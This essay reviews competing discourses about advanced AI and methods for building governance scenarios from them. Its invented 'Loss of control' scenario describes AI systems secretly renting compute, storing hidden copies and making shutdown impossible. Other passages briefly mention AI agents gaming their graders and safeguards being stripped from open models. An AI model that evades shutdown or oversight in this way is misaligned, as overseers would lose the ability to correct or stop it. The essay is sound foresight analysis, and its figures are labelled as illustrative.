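People who fear that advanced AI will cause human extinction start with what companies are trying to build. Systems that pursue goals on their own are worth more than systems that wait for instructions, and MIRI points out that the leading companies are explicitly trying to make them. If such a system became more capable than people and its goals differed from theirs, it would have reason to gather resources and prevent anyone from switching it off, whatever its goals were and even if it had no hostility toward people. Other industries learn from accidents, as nuclear regulators did after Three Mile Island and Fukushima, but people who lose control of a superintelligent system may get no second attempt. On this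 view, a halt is justified even though it would delay the benefits of AI if the warnings proved wrong, because that delay would be far less harmful than extinction.

Accelerationists begin with economic growth. "We believe everything good is downstream of growth", Andreessen writes, and he argues that only technology can sustain growth indefinitely, because resources are finite and populations can shrink. In this view, AI multiplies the intelligence people use to solve every other problem, so delaying it also harms people, such as patients with diseases that faster research would have cured. No regulator can know in advance which uses of AI will prove valuable, but people can find out through trial and error in markets. Andreessen also objects to large AI companies using fear of AI to win protection from competitors, and many people who dislike large companies would agree.

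Critical scholars begin with people whom AI has already harmed. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues quote Lucia Rafanelli's example of a woman who is refused a job because a sexist AI system rejects her résumé. The people who wrote the program and those who decided to use it have power over her, and blaming "the AI" excuses both. DAIR proposes basing research on what communities need, paying community members who take part, and accepting that sometimes the right decision is not to build a system. The argument extends to more powerful systems, because a society that cannot hold a company responsible for its recruitment software has little reason to expect control over AI that can do most of the company's work.

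People who think in terms of national competition assume that rival countries will not wait. Oldenburg and Papyshev find this view in a 2025 US executive order, which says that the country must "act decisively to retain global leadership in artificial intelligence". They also describe a Russian strategy of avoiding dependence on Western platforms, and a Chinese policy that treats AI as indispensable to social stability and economic modernisation. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that military and policy circles, including the RAND Corporation, compare AGI to nuclear technology and warn of an arms race between the United States and China. The strongest argument for this view is that a country that slows down alone gives the lead, and much of the power to set the rules, to whoever continues, without stopping the technology. Even a government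 that wants restraint could therefore think it foolish to go first.

Oldenburg and Papyshev treat geopolitical advantage as part of accelerationism, but there are good reasons to separate them. China pursues its aims through central planning, which Andreessen would reject. A committed accelerationist would oppose a treaty limiting AI development worldwide even if every country obeyed it, whereas a government that mainly fears falling behind might sign if it could verify that its rivals were complying.

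### Who is missing from the list?

Critical scholars often speak about workers, but this is no substitute for hearing from workers themselves. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues describe the poorly paid people, many in poorer countries, whose labour keeps AI models running while rich countries take most of the profit. But they drew their sample from prominent technology commentators, such as developers, investors, economists and journalists. A union of data workers might want the AI industry to keep expanding and to pay them properly. Its position would differ from those of MIRI, which wants a halt, Andreessen, who trusts the market to set wages, and any critic who would rather the systems did not exist.

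The governments of poorer countries are hard to place for a similar reason. Barkett cites research finding that the public, particularly in the global South, puts more weight on precaution, fair distribution and local control than the technical communities that build AI do. Governments there may have other priorities. Oldenburg and Papyshev report that Brazil's national strategies treat AI as a precondition for progress and concentrate on industrial competitiveness. Brazil is far from the poorest of countries, and a finance minister in a much poorer one might worry less about dangerous AI than about who will sell her government access to it, and on what terms.

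This literature often uses religious language but rarely includes religious speakers. Bareis and colleagues detect an almost "messianic" confidence in some papers, Garibay-Petersen and colleagues write of salvation and damnation, and Barkett compares Altman to a prophet. None of them treats a religious tradition as a discourse with its own account of advanced AI. One of the 81 papers applies the thought of the Catholic theologian Romano Guardini to intelligent machines, but Bareis and colleagues discuss it mainly for its definition of such a machine. A religious community that thinks some kinds of work or care belong to people might object to advanced AI even if it were safe, fairly shared and under national control. A government that considered only the arguments above would not be prepared for that objection.

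No study can include every group, and Oldenburg and Papyshev explicitly leave activists, Indigenous people and geographic differences to later research. A practical test for adding a group is whether it would name a problem or solution not already on the list. The data workers would, but a third chief executive with the same vision as Altman and Amodei would not.

### Do influential visions close off alternatives?

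An influential vision can shut out other futures without anyone arguing against them. Barkett calls this foreclosure and traces it in the essays by Altman and Amodei. Altman puts an "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, which makes AGI look like the next stage in a series rather than the result of decisions by particular companies and investors. He sums up years of disputed research in three words, "deep learning worked". Both men acknowledge risks but continue the same optimistic story. Neither mentions competitors, revenue or what his company owes its investors. Readers who accept this account may discuss how society should prepare for AGI, but they are unlikely to ask whether anyone should build it, how fast, or under whose control.

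Belsunces Gonçalves suggests how such a vision can last. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints its buyers. In "deep hype", promoters promise to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, so nobody can show that they have failed, and investors keep paying. Disagreement about what AGI is, what it would do, when it would arrive and how it would make money also helps the hype last.

This exaggerates how hard the promises are to check. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that AGI would begin to arrive in 2030, a prediction anyone will be able to check that year. The larger problem is how AGI is defined. Belsunces Gonçalves cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft set the threshold for AGI at $100 billion in profits. A company could earn that much from a system that most researchers would not call general, or build a general system and earn less.

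There is little evidence that these visions close off alternatives. Barkett studied the essays but not their readers. Oldenburg and Papyshev see traces of the discourses in laws and strategies, such as a 2023 US executive order that used 10²⁶ computing operations as a trigger for regulation, but they say it is unclear how the ideas reach policymakers. Bareis and colleagues argue that public attention is limited, so attention to extinction leaves less for present harms. This is plausible, but they don't measure it, and some of the cases they mention suggest the opposite. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction in a 2023 speech, yet Oldenburg and Papyshev describe the EU's AI Act as a law about present harms. Supporters of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for AI models, warned of catastrophe, but the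 governor vetoed the bill.

Investment probably closes off more options than rhetoric does. Belsunces Gonçalves points to Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure project whose supporters justify it by the need to stay competitive in AI. Politicians can easily drop a slogan, but the owners of half-built data centres will lobby for a future that uses them.

An influential story can also be true. A hurricane warning frightens people, raises a television station's audience and dominates conversation, but none of this affects where the storm will go. The motives of the people telling a story are only a reason to check it. Barkett likewise says the point is not that Altman and Amodei are wrong about AGI. Unlike hurricane warnings, though, confident promises about AI attract money that helps to fulfil them. A prediction that comes true in this way was correct, but the future it described was not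 inevitable.

All of this applies to people who write scenarios, because they join the debate they describe. Belsunces Gonçalves lists scenarios, metaphors and prototypes among the ways people make a technology that does not yet exist seem real. If a ministry commissions four scenarios and all of them feature superintelligent AI by 2035, its officials may spend the next year discussing how to respond and forget that the date was an assumption. The writers could reduce this risk by including one future in which progress stalls and another in which a society decides not to build such systems. They could also say which groups they left out. Bareis and colleagues suggest further material that their 81 papers ignored as a starting point, including conflict over chips, financial bubbles and the costs of climate change.

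Scholars of discourse also take part in the debate. Oldenburg and Papyshev end by recommending "pragmatic governance", in which officials observe what AI does, try out rules on a small scale and revise them. An analyst could fairly list pragmatism as a fifth discourse, since it has all the parts of one: a problem (dogmatism), a cause (belief in fixed futures), experts (people who collect evidence) and a solution (experiment). They acknowledge the objection that some dangers may become visible only when it is too late, and reply that most AI failures so far have been gradual and observable. MIRI could accept that description of the past and still deny that it applies to superintelligent AI.

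### Speakers change sides

A list of discourses also needs dates beside the names, because people and governments can change their positions much faster than the arguments change. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Garibay-Petersen and colleagues quote, said in 2023 that until a few months earlier he had thought the longer-term danger of AI was too distant to worry about. By October 2024 the European Commission had appointed him to chair one of the groups drafting its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014 and later allied himself with Donald Trump, whose 2025 order treats regulation as an obstacle to American leadership. The US government moved from its 2023 computing threshold to that order in little more than a year, after a change of president.

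People may seem to have changed their views when they are only addressing a different audience. In May 2023, Altman told the US Senate that AGI could be dangerous, and that government and industry together could manage the risks. His September 2024 essay mentions the risks briefly before returning to the benefits. An analyst cannot tell from the texts alone whether he had become more optimistic or was speaking differently to the general public than he had to senators.

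It is therefore safer to treat a discourse as a set of assumptions, and to treat "this company holds it" as a separate claim that may stop being true. For example, planners might count on a company's support for a licensing plan because its chief executive once spoke in favour of regulation. They should test the plan in at least one scenario where the company no longer supports regulation.

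## What futures has the method produced for AI?

Researchers have applied causal layered analysis to AI several times, but mostly to AI in general or to how organisations adopt it. No known study derives scenarios for AGI or superintelligence from rival discourses and then tests governance plans on them, though one may exist in a thesis or a small journal. Metafuture's *Articles by Sohail Inayatullah*, a list that runs to 2026, has no title on AGI or superintelligence, but it omits at least one article on AI that he published that year.

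### Studies that apply the layers to AI

*To Augment Human Capacity* (Farrow, 2019) covers the longest period, 5,000 years of AI. Elissa Farrow, of the University of the Sunshine Coast in Australia, combines CLA with Foucault's idea of discontinuity, a break at which one way of thinking gives way to another. She traces AI to a human drive to extend mental and physical capacity, gain advantage and survive. She also argues that war, displacement, demographic change, protectionism and worries about energy and ecology have changed headlines, institutional responses, research priorities and the worldviews behind AI. Her material is historical, and a subject that goes back 5,000 years is much broader than advanced AI.

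For *Organisational Artificial Intelligence Future Scenarios* (Farrow, 2020), Farrow also worked with groups, using CLA alongside scenarios. In two workshops, 15 people contributed more than 180 pieces of data on how organisations might adapt to AI. She accepts that two workshops do not make a detailed empirical study. In *Extending the Participant’s Voice to Guide Artificial Intelligence Transformation Using Futures Methodology*, Farrow applies CLA's layers to user stories, which are short statements of what a particular kind of user needs from a system, to produce guiding principles for teams that deploy AI. These principles could help a manager introducing new software, but they don't give a government a future in which to test a licensing law.

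*Love, Power, and Spirit* (Milojević and Inayatullah, 2026) comes closer to that. Milojević and Inayatullah draw mainly on their own experience and add remarks from workshops they have led. Inayatullah co-wrote an article on the rights of robots in 1988 and still thinks machines might one day be sentient and have legal standing. Milojević, who grew up in Yugoslavia and long distrusted technology, found that ChatGPT spared her the time and expense of having copy editors correct her English.

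Their four scenarios range from no change to radical change. In the "Wild West Web", companies do as they please, public education declines and insecure gig work spreads. In "Don't Rock the Virtual Boat", governments regulate as little as possible because they fear missing the AI revolution, while an uneven basic income helps young people as traditional jobs disappear. In the adaptive future, cooperative AI platforms spread wealth and AI tutors are everywhere. In the radical future, humans, AI and spirit evolve together, and people picture society as a mycelium, the network of fungal threads connecting trees in a forest. Most of this concerns AI in general. An AI tutor doesn't need to match skilled people across most cognitive work, but AI might need to do so for jobs as we know them to disappear.

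Milojević and Inayatullah did not derive these scenarios from the layers of CLA. Their CLA table comes after the scenarios and has only two columns, current reality and transformed reality. The transformed column takes its headlines and economy from the adaptive future but its worldview and metaphors from the radical one, so a reader cannot trace either scenario through all four layers. The scenarios also don't represent rival camps. Nobody who would defend the Wild West Web helped to write it, and no defender would choose its other name, "Techbrotopia". Weak regulation is part of what defines their second scenario, so a government could not use it to test strong regulation.

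The article's most useful material for a scenario writer concerns drop-down menus. Online forms often require people born in Yugoslavia to pick one of the countries that replaced it before they can continue. Milojević and Inayatullah argue that exclusions like this can end in physical harm, and they cite two deaths. Hamid Khazaei, an Iranian asylum seeker, died of a treatable infection after delays in Australia's offshore detention system, and Wishma Sandamali, a Sri Lankan woman, died in immigration detention in Japan. But both cases involve neglect by officials, and Milojević and Inayatullah don't identify an automated decision that caused either death. They call the link between digital omission and human erasure "measurable" but don't measure it. A scenario writer can still reasonably use the link if it is presented as a hypothesis.

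### Studies that come close

The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* comes nearest to connecting AGI scenarios with governance. The project, run by an international network of futures researchers, collected the views of 55 AGI leaders on 22 questions. Then 335 futurists, diplomats and AGI experts from 65 countries assessed 40 possible regulations and guidelines and five models of global governance. In the last phase, five authors wrote scenarios to 2035 that range from failure to success, so the assessors could not test the regulations against them. One of the five authors is Ben Goertzel, whom Belsunces Gonçalves credits with coining the term AGI and describes as openly opposed to regulating it. His opposition may indicate which discourse influenced his scenario, but the project describes the five scenarios as outcomes of governance,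 not as the futures of rival camps.

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, offer five scenarios for the transition to advanced AI, including paths on which its capabilities level off. They used expert consultation and morphological analysis, starting from variables rather than from rival accounts of the present. Dal-Christiansen (2020), in *Between Hype and Scaremongering in an Age of AI*, a master's thesis at Copenhagen Business School, starts with three existing AI scenarios and works back to the story of technological progress within them.

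The gap may exist because people who forecast AGI and people who use CLA tend to have different training and interests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concentrates on expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and trend extrapolation. But it suggests that narrative methods may be especially useful for thinking about breaks from trends, and notes that science fiction writers explored cyberspace and the attention economy before either existed. Futures researchers disagree sharply about AGI. *Navigating the AGI Discourse in Foresight*, from the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, calls AGI one of the most polarising topics in the field and asks how to explore it without getting lost in "speculative extremes".

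### Sorting futures by attitude

Other researchers have sorted AI futures by camp without using the layers. In *The forthcoming Artificial Intelligence (AI) revolution* (2017), Spyros Makridakis, a scholar of forecasting, asks what people will do when computers and robots can perform practically every task as well as humans and much more cheaply. He finds four answers in the debate.

- Optimists, led by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, expect machines to reach human intelligence around 2029. Genetic engineering would then slow ageing, nanotechnology would make goods from cheap materials, and people would work only when they wanted to.
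- Pessimists include the computer scientist Bill Joy. He argued in 2000 that people will let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until people depend on them and are afraid to choose for themselves.
- Pragmatists, among whom Makridakis places Sam Altman and the physicist Michio Kaku, think that regulation, and research into AI that assists people, can keep humans ahead. If all else fails, a chip in every thinking machine could disable it.
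- Doubters follow the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who denied that anyone could capture human expertise in formal rules.

These would make an uneven set of scenarios for testing a plan. The pessimists accept much of what the optimists predict, including robots that do all the work, but fear that people would become something like the computers' pets. The pragmatists mainly offer a policy, and their future goes well because the policy works. Only the doubters describe a world in which the technology fails to arrive, and Makridakis dismisses them, arguing that computers have since mastered chess and learned to drive.

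His own forecasting record is a reason to keep the doubters in the set. In 1995 he predicted what the digital revolution would bring by 2015. He correctly foresaw online shopping and unattended factories, but missed how important the internet and smartphones would become. Having missed changes that large, he should hesitate to discard a future because it looks unlikely to him. The doubters also had some support in a 2016 survey he cites, in which a quarter of the 80 respondents said that superintelligence would never arrive.

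Makridakis rarely works out which institutions each group's future would contain, but comes close when discussing driving. If self-driving vehicles cause fewer accidents, legislators may eventually forbid people to drive. Once people admit that computers are better drivers, they have less reason to object when computers run nuclear plants or choose economic policies. Makridakis gives people a motive at each step, so readers can see exactly where they disagree.

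### Separating AI from the society around it

A discourse usually combines a claim about technology with a claim about society. Accelerationists, for instance, expect both fast progress and free markets. *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society* (Virmajoki and Laakkonen, 2024) proposes that the analyst keep the two kinds of claim separate at first. The analyst writes one set of scenarios for the development of AI and another for a context, which can be anything from the whole world to a small group. She then "injects" the AI scenarios into the contexts and works out what happens in each combination.

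They argue this from the history of the atomic bomb. The United States first tested one in July 1945, near the end of the Second World War, and the Cold War followed. If physicists had known how to build it in the early 1930s, during the Depression, when Germany was about to rearm and Japan was expanding in Asia, governments might have used it early in regional wars, or fear of it might have prevented a larger war. The weapon would have been the same in either case, so no one could have predicted which would happen just from knowing how it worked.

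Virmajoki and Laakkonen illustrate the method with software that groups related research papers from different fields. In a university that already encourages departments to work together, the software speeds up joint projects and may help create new fields. In a university whose departments work separately, few people use it and little changes.

The example is helpful, but advanced AI is a much harder case. A university can get better search software and stay much the same, but it could hardly stay the same if AI systems did most of its research. Virmajoki and Laakkonen recognise that AI and its context may change each other, yet an analyst who injects AI into a finished context has to rewrite that context almost immediately. *Why do we need social singularity?* supports their basic point, arguing that scenarios are unrealistically simple if they leave out technology's place in society.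 It credits recent accounts of gradual AI risk with covering the economy, culture, law, politics and the military together.

Someone building scenarios from discourses can use injection as a check. For example, they could ask whether the accelerationists' fast progress would still lead to abundance in a world of hostile states. Four paths for AI and four societies would give 16 combinations, which is few enough to consider, though too many to write up.

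### An illustration with four discourses

The table illustrates how the missing study might begin. It fills in the four layers for the discourses of people who fear extinction, accelerationists, critics of present harms, and people who think in terms of national competition. All the headlines are invented, as are the dates, figures and events in the scenarios that follow.

| Layer | Existential risk | Accelerationist | Critical | National competition |
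|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litany | "AI chief admits his product could kill us all" | "Red tape holds up cancer drug designed by AI" | "Benefits software rejects thousands in error" | "Rival's new model closes the gap" |
| System | Companies compete to build systems that pursue goals on their own, and nobody knows how to control them | Permits, lawsuits and cautious officials delay useful inventions | A few firms sell automated decisions, and people harmed by them have nowhere to appeal | Rival states pay for chips and laboratories, and neither can check what the other is building |
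| Worldview | Whatever is more capable than people will end up in charge unless its goals match theirs | Growth makes every other problem easier, and free people find its uses sooner than officials do | Whoever pays for a technology decides whom it serves | Safety comes from being ahead, and restraint by one side rewards the other |
| Myth or metaphor | Summoning the demon | The horn of plenty | The form with no box for you | The race for the bomb |

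Three of the metaphors come from the debate. Makridakis quotes Elon Musk on "summoning the demon", the form is based on Milojević and Inayatullah's drop-down menus, and Virmajoki and Laakkonen compare AI with the bomb at length. An analyst chose the horn of plenty to represent Andreessen's hope that material scarcity will end.

Before writing, the analyst sets all four scenarios between 2027 and 2036 and assumes in each that its discourse is right about how the world works. The scenarios contain no new licensing laws, treaties or liability rules for AI, so that a government can insert its own plan later. This treats the discourses unequally. Accelerationists want governments to leave AI alone, so their scenario includes the policy they favour, while the others leave out MIRI's halt and the critics' reforms.

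### Loss of control, from metaphor to events

In stories about summoning demons, a magician calls up a spirit to do something he cannot. He draws a circle to contain it, and it serves him well until it finds a gap. The analyst looks for an institution or event that corresponds to each part of the story and writes down a reason for each choice.

1. **The service becomes a market.** By 2030, three companies sell advanced AI systems that pursue a goal for months without further instructions. The reason is commercial, because customers pay more for these than for systems that wait for orders.
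2. **The circle becomes a safety test.** The magician draws his own circle, and each company tests its own systems. Governments receive the results but cannot repeat the tests, because almost everyone who knows how to do so works for the companies.
3. **The magician's reliance becomes a staffing policy.** Joy expected people to leave decisions to machines that decide better. In the scenario, organisations do so, and then save money by no longer training people for that work. By 2033, AI systems make 70% of purchasing and staffing decisions in large companies and government departments.
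4. **The gap becomes a discovery.** In 2034, auditors find that systems from two of the companies have been renting computing power through ordinary supply contracts and storing working copies of themselves there. Nobody told them to. The reason comes from the discourse itself, which holds that a system with almost any goal benefits from having more resources and from being hard to switch off.

Several governments then order the companies to shut the systems down. Within hours, hospitals cannot order medicine and employers cannot pay wages. The governments withdraw the order after two days, as pharmacies run out of insulin. By 2036, parliaments still pass laws, but the AI systems determine which take effect.

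A critic would probably attack the hidden copies first. The market, the companies' testing of their own systems and the loss of trained staff require only that people seek profit and convenience, but the copies require AI systems to pursue, unnoticed, goals their makers did not intend. The scenario is also milder than the extinction MIRI warns of, because people are still alive in 2036. This lets a planner ask what governments could have done at each date, but a plan that copes with this scenario might still fail against the danger MIRI describes.

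### The other three scenarios

The rapid abundance scenario is based on the metaphor of a horn that never empties. If there is always more, nobody needs to ration it, so the main institutions are markets with few permits. Advanced AI arrives in 2029, and by 2031 about 40 companies sell it because its methods are easy to copy. The price of a legal opinion or a medical diagnosis falls by 90%. From 2030 the economy grows by 8% a year, which makes it nearly 60% larger after six years, and new drugs begin to slow ageing. People still complain, because many lawyers lose their incomes and courts receive ten times as many lawsuits now that suing someone costs almost nothing. The scenario's weakest link is between plenty and sharing, since the metaphor doesn't specify who owns the horn. If a few of the 40 companies bought the rest, output could keep growing while most people saw little of it.

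In Entrenched harm, a person filling in a form cannot find a box that fits, and the clerk has no power to add one. The analyst develops this into a scenario where two suppliers sell software that decides on benefits, visas and jobs. Their contracts keep its workings secret, and appeals go back to the same software. It wrongly refuses 3% of applicants with ordinary employment records but 12% of those who live by informal work, because its developers trained it mostly on payslips. When advanced AI arrives in 2032, ministries use it to make many more decisions with the same categories. After a newspaper reports that a seamstress has lost her home, one supplier adds "other" to its list of occupations, but everyone who selects it waits 14 months. The average waiting time still falls, and ministers boast about it. The critics argue that much better AI would go on making the same mistakes because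 the ministries pay for the system and lose almost nothing when it fails people with little influence.

The State race scenario follows the history of the atomic bomb. In Virmajoki and Laakkonen's account, Einstein's letter of August 1939 warned President Roosevelt that Germany might be exploring atomic weapons, and the United States accelerated its research. In the scenario, a leaked intelligence estimate has the same effect in 2028. Two powers put their leading AI companies under military direction, make the research secret and stop selling chips to each other's allies. One power reaches advanced AI in 2030 and the other seven months later. Safety testing shrinks from twelve weeks to two, because the generals think every extra week helps the enemy. In 2033 somebody sabotages a data centre, and each side blames the other. Smaller countries have to choose one power's AI systems and accept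 its terms. The comparison with the bomb is weakest at the end of the race, because everyone at the 1945 test could see that the bomb worked, but neither power can be sure that it has won a race in AI. Neither therefore knows when it could safely slow down.

### Hopes and fears left out

Each discourse contains a future its speakers hope for and one they fear. Belsunces Gonçalves finds the same pairing in visions of AGI, which present it as both a breakthrough for civilisation and a possible catastrophe. People who fear extinction hope for a lasting halt to AI development, and accelerationists fear a world where caution keeps cures from the sick. Critics hope for technology that communities control, much like Milojević and Inayatullah's adaptive future. People who think in terms of national competition hope their own country will gain a lasting lead.

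The illustration keeps only the future that each discourse stresses most, which gives three feared futures and one hoped-for future. Leaving out the others could cause a test to miss weaknesses in a plan. For example, a government might plan to fund its AI inspectors with fees on training new models. If the world halted such training, the fees would stop just when the inspectors had to check that nobody was secretly continuing it. None of the four scenarios would reveal this weakness, because companies or states keep training new models in all of them.

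## Do different discourses yield different futures?

Different discourses yield different futures, but not necessarily a distinct one for each discourse. The four illustrative scenarios (Loss of control, Rapid abundance, Entrenched harm and State race) come from camps that disagree about almost everything. Yet in three of the four, a few organisations control AI, most people gain little, and states distrust one another. Testing a law against all four may therefore amount to fewer than four separate tests.

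### Events, causes and judgements

Scenarios can differ in what happens, why it happens, or how people judge it. Differences in what happens are the easiest to use for testing governance plans. In Loss of control, governments order AI companies to shut down their systems and withdraw the order two days later, whereas in Rapid abundance nobody gives such an order. The order and its withdrawal would test any plan for an emergency shutdown.

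Different causes can matter even when the events look the same. Suppose hospitals cannot order medicine for two days. In Loss of control, this happens because governments have switched off the AI systems that order it. In State race, it could happen because somebody has sabotaged a data centre. A law that made companies search for hidden copies of their AI systems might prevent the shutdown but would not prevent the sabotage.

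Disagreement about whether a future is good doesn't change the conditions a plan must survive. In Rapid abundance, the price of a legal opinion falls by 90% and many lawyers lose their incomes. An accelerationist would call this progress, while the lawyers might call it a disaster. If an analyst wrote a separate scenario for each view, a plan would do equally well in both, because nothing it depends on would differ. The planner still needs to know about the disagreement, since people who judge the outcome differently will also disagree about whether the plan succeeded. And if the lawyers act on their view by blockading the courts, the blockade is an event and belongs in the scenario.

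### How far apart are the four scenarios?

One simple way to compare scenarios is to describe each with the same few two-valued variables and count how many differ. The codes below are illustrative.

| Scenario | Progress | Human control | Development | Regulation | Gains | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Fast | Lost | Concentrated | Weak | Narrow | Rivalrous |
| Rapid abundance | Fast | Kept | Dispersed | Weak | Broad | Cooperative |
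| Entrenched harm | Slow | Kept | Concentrated | Weak | Narrow | Rivalrous |
| State race | Fast | Kept | Concentrated | Strong | Narrow | Rivalrous |

Rapid abundance differs from each of the other three on four of the six variables, while those three differ from one another on only two. For example, Loss of control and Entrenched harm differ only in the speed of progress and in whether people keep control.

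The four scenarios form six pairs, and the average distance between them is (4 + 4 + 4 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 6 = 3. Four combinations picked at random would also differ on about three variables on average. The highest possible average is four, which would require every variable to split the scenarios two against two, but here every variable splits them three against one.

Six two-valued variables allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, of which the set covers four. The low number matters less than which kinds of world are missing, because some of the other combinations make little sense and officials would not read 64 scenarios. Development is dispersed only in the scenario where everything else goes well, so the set cannot be used to test a plan for a world where dozens of developers operate in hostile countries. No scenario combines strong regulation with cooperative states, the conditions under which a treaty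 might be easiest to enforce.

Some of the codes are also debatable. Only State race describes relations between states in any detail, so the analyst had to infer them for the other scenarios. "Slow" progress in Entrenched harm means advanced AI arrives in 2032, only two or three years later than in the other scenarios. State race counts as strongly regulated because generals direct the companies, although no one independent checks whether the systems are safe. An analyst who reserved "strong" for independent safety rules would code its regulation as weak. State race would then differ from Loss of control only in that people keep control, and from Entrenched harm only in speed.

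### Three fears and a hope

The three similar scenarios are feared futures, and Rapid abundance is the hoped-for one. People who disagree about AI can still fear much the same world, in which a few powerful organisations are accountable to nobody. Some of the apparent difference between discourses is therefore a difference between optimism and pessimism.

An analyst can separate the two by writing both a hoped-for and a feared future for each discourse. This adds four scenarios to the illustration:

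| Scenario | Where it comes from | Progress | Human control | Development | Regulation | Gains | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide halt | Hope of people who fear extinction | Slow | Kept | Concentrated | Strong | Broad | Cooperative |
| Withheld cures | Accelerationists' fear | Slow | Kept | Concentrated | Strong | Narrow | Rivalrous |
| Community control | Critics' hope | Slow | Kept | Dispersed | Strong | Broad | Cooperative |
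| Lasting lead | Hope of people who think in terms of national competition | Fast | Kept | Concentrated | Strong | Narrow | Rivalrous |

Rapid abundance is now similar to another scenario, Community control, and differs from it only in the speed of progress and the strength of regulation. Community control differs from Loss of control on all six variables. The set also now includes scenarios in which regulation is strong and states cooperate.

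Lasting lead has the same code as State race. It is the same race after one side has won, and the winning country's citizens would welcome what everyone else had dreaded. The two therefore differ largely in how people judge them. They also differ in events, because a race that has ended no longer forces anyone to cut safety testing, but none of the six variables records this.

If the analyst has room for only four scenarios, the most widely spaced four of the eight are Loss of control, Rapid abundance, Withheld cures and Community control. The average distance between them is 23/6, or about 3.8. But this selection leaves out State race, which a government worried about a war over chips would be foolish to omit. Distance helps the analyst spot near-duplicates, but it cannot determine which futures a particular government needs to consider.

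### The result depends on the variables

Three of the variables (development, gains and relations between states) separate Rapid abundance from the other original scenarios but do not separate those others from one another. If the three always change together, the analyst has counted one difference three times. Merging them into a single variable (whether AI is shared or captured) leaves four variables. Every pair of the original scenarios then differs on exactly two, so the cluster disappears.

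There is a case for keeping the variables separate, because they seem able to change independently. Forty companies could sell AI while their shareholders kept most of the money, and states could cooperate even if two firms dominated the market. But if dispersed development makes broad gains more likely, as it probably does, the count of four somewhat exaggerates how unusual Rapid abundance is.

An analyst can also inflate the distances by adding variables that suit the stories. For example, adding a variable for whether companies or armies direct the research would move State race one step further from each of the other three. It is safer to choose variables the plan depends on, and to choose them before writing anything.

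### Building futures from variables instead

Analysts can also start with the variables and add the stories later. Özcan and colleagues did this for the scenarios that the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published in July 2025. They listed 25 parameters that could change major decisions about policy, investment or research. They kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another and defined each as something that either happens or doesn't. One is whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster. Another is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, agree to binding limits on AI development.

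Nine such parameters give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team looked at parameters in pairs and triplets, discarded combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. Twenty outside experts then commented on drafts. The team had assumed an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but some experts expected a long stand-off, so it wrote both as endings to the same scenario. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five scenarios, each with two endings, arranged by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or several dominate development.

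One of the five, Plateau, has no counterpart among the four illustrative scenarios, all of which assume that advanced AI arrives by 2032. In Plateau, AI companies run short of good training data, and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks. The leading company stakes its future on a training run with five times more computing power than any publicly known model has used. In one ending, A bright winter, the run disappoints, AI shares collapse, and people gradually find good uses for the tools they already have. In another ending, Decentralised mayhem, the run succeeds, and a rival soon releases a similar model for anyone to download. A research collective breaks its safeguards, and hackers use the unrestricted versions, which nobody can recall, to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments.

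Before governments respond, Decentralised mayhem could have the same code as Entrenched harm except that development is dispersed. But a single difference can determine whether a plan works. A plan to supervise two suppliers might work well in Entrenched harm but would be nearly useless against the thousands of anonymous copies in Decentralised mayhem. Counting differences treats every variable as equally important, which is rarely true for a particular plan.

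Discourses can produce a plateau scenario. The doubters in Makridakis's survey of the AI debate expect something like a plateau, so an analyst who had included them would have had a reason to write one. A plateau is harder to leave out when analysts start with variables, because they have to decide explicitly what happens if AI research doesn't speed up.

None of the nine core parameters in the Centre's procedure covers who gains from AI or who suffers. The team dropped job loss because it depends largely on how autonomous AI systems are, and public backlash because it acts through other parameters, such as the chance of a treaty. Dropping them made the parameters more independent of each other but removed much of what critical scholars care about. The stories bring some of it back, such as the street protests in Decentralised mayhem, but writers can easily overlook a subject in the other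 stories when no parameter covers it.

People from rival camps would also have challenged some of the combinations the team discarded. The team left out a future where powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers and the set had to stay small. Many accelerationists would defend that future. The team also ruled out an escalating race between the United States and China unless AI can greatly speed up AI research, since governments would otherwise have too little reason to race. But governments can act on mistaken beliefs, as the United States did when it hurried to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which never came close to having one.

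Readers can at least see these decisions, object to them and catch mistakes. For example, the Centre defines a narrow American lead over China as less than one year, but when it explains why it removed one combination, it describes the same parameter as a lead of at least one year. An analyst who turns a metaphor into a story in her head leaves no comparable record for readers to check.

The Centre also attached numbers to its scenarios. The largest training run initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in Plateau and 3.5 in Takeoff, the scenario of runaway progress, and growth later slows in both. The numbers help readers see how far the scenarios diverge, but the team chose them to fit the scenarios, so they are not independent evidence that the scenarios differ.

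### Grouping futures by expert ratings

An earlier project used more variables and had a computer do the grouping. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, listed 14 aspects of AI's future, such as how suddenly it improves and who develops it. Each had three or four possible states, which gives 15,116,544 combinations. AI researchers, risk analysts and members of online AI safety forums rated every state separately, in 42 surveys about impact and 79 about likelihood. The researchers paired the states, averaged their ratings and used a standard clustering program to sort 1,120 pairs into four groups, from which they wrote four futures:

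- In Balancing Act, countries turn inward and AI stays weak for more than 40 years.
- In Accelerating Change, large companies gain power faster than institutions can adapt.
- In Shadow Intelligent Networks, many limited systems communicate, organise themselves and become hard to control.
- In Emergence, an arms race ends in a sudden leap by one centralised system outside the West.

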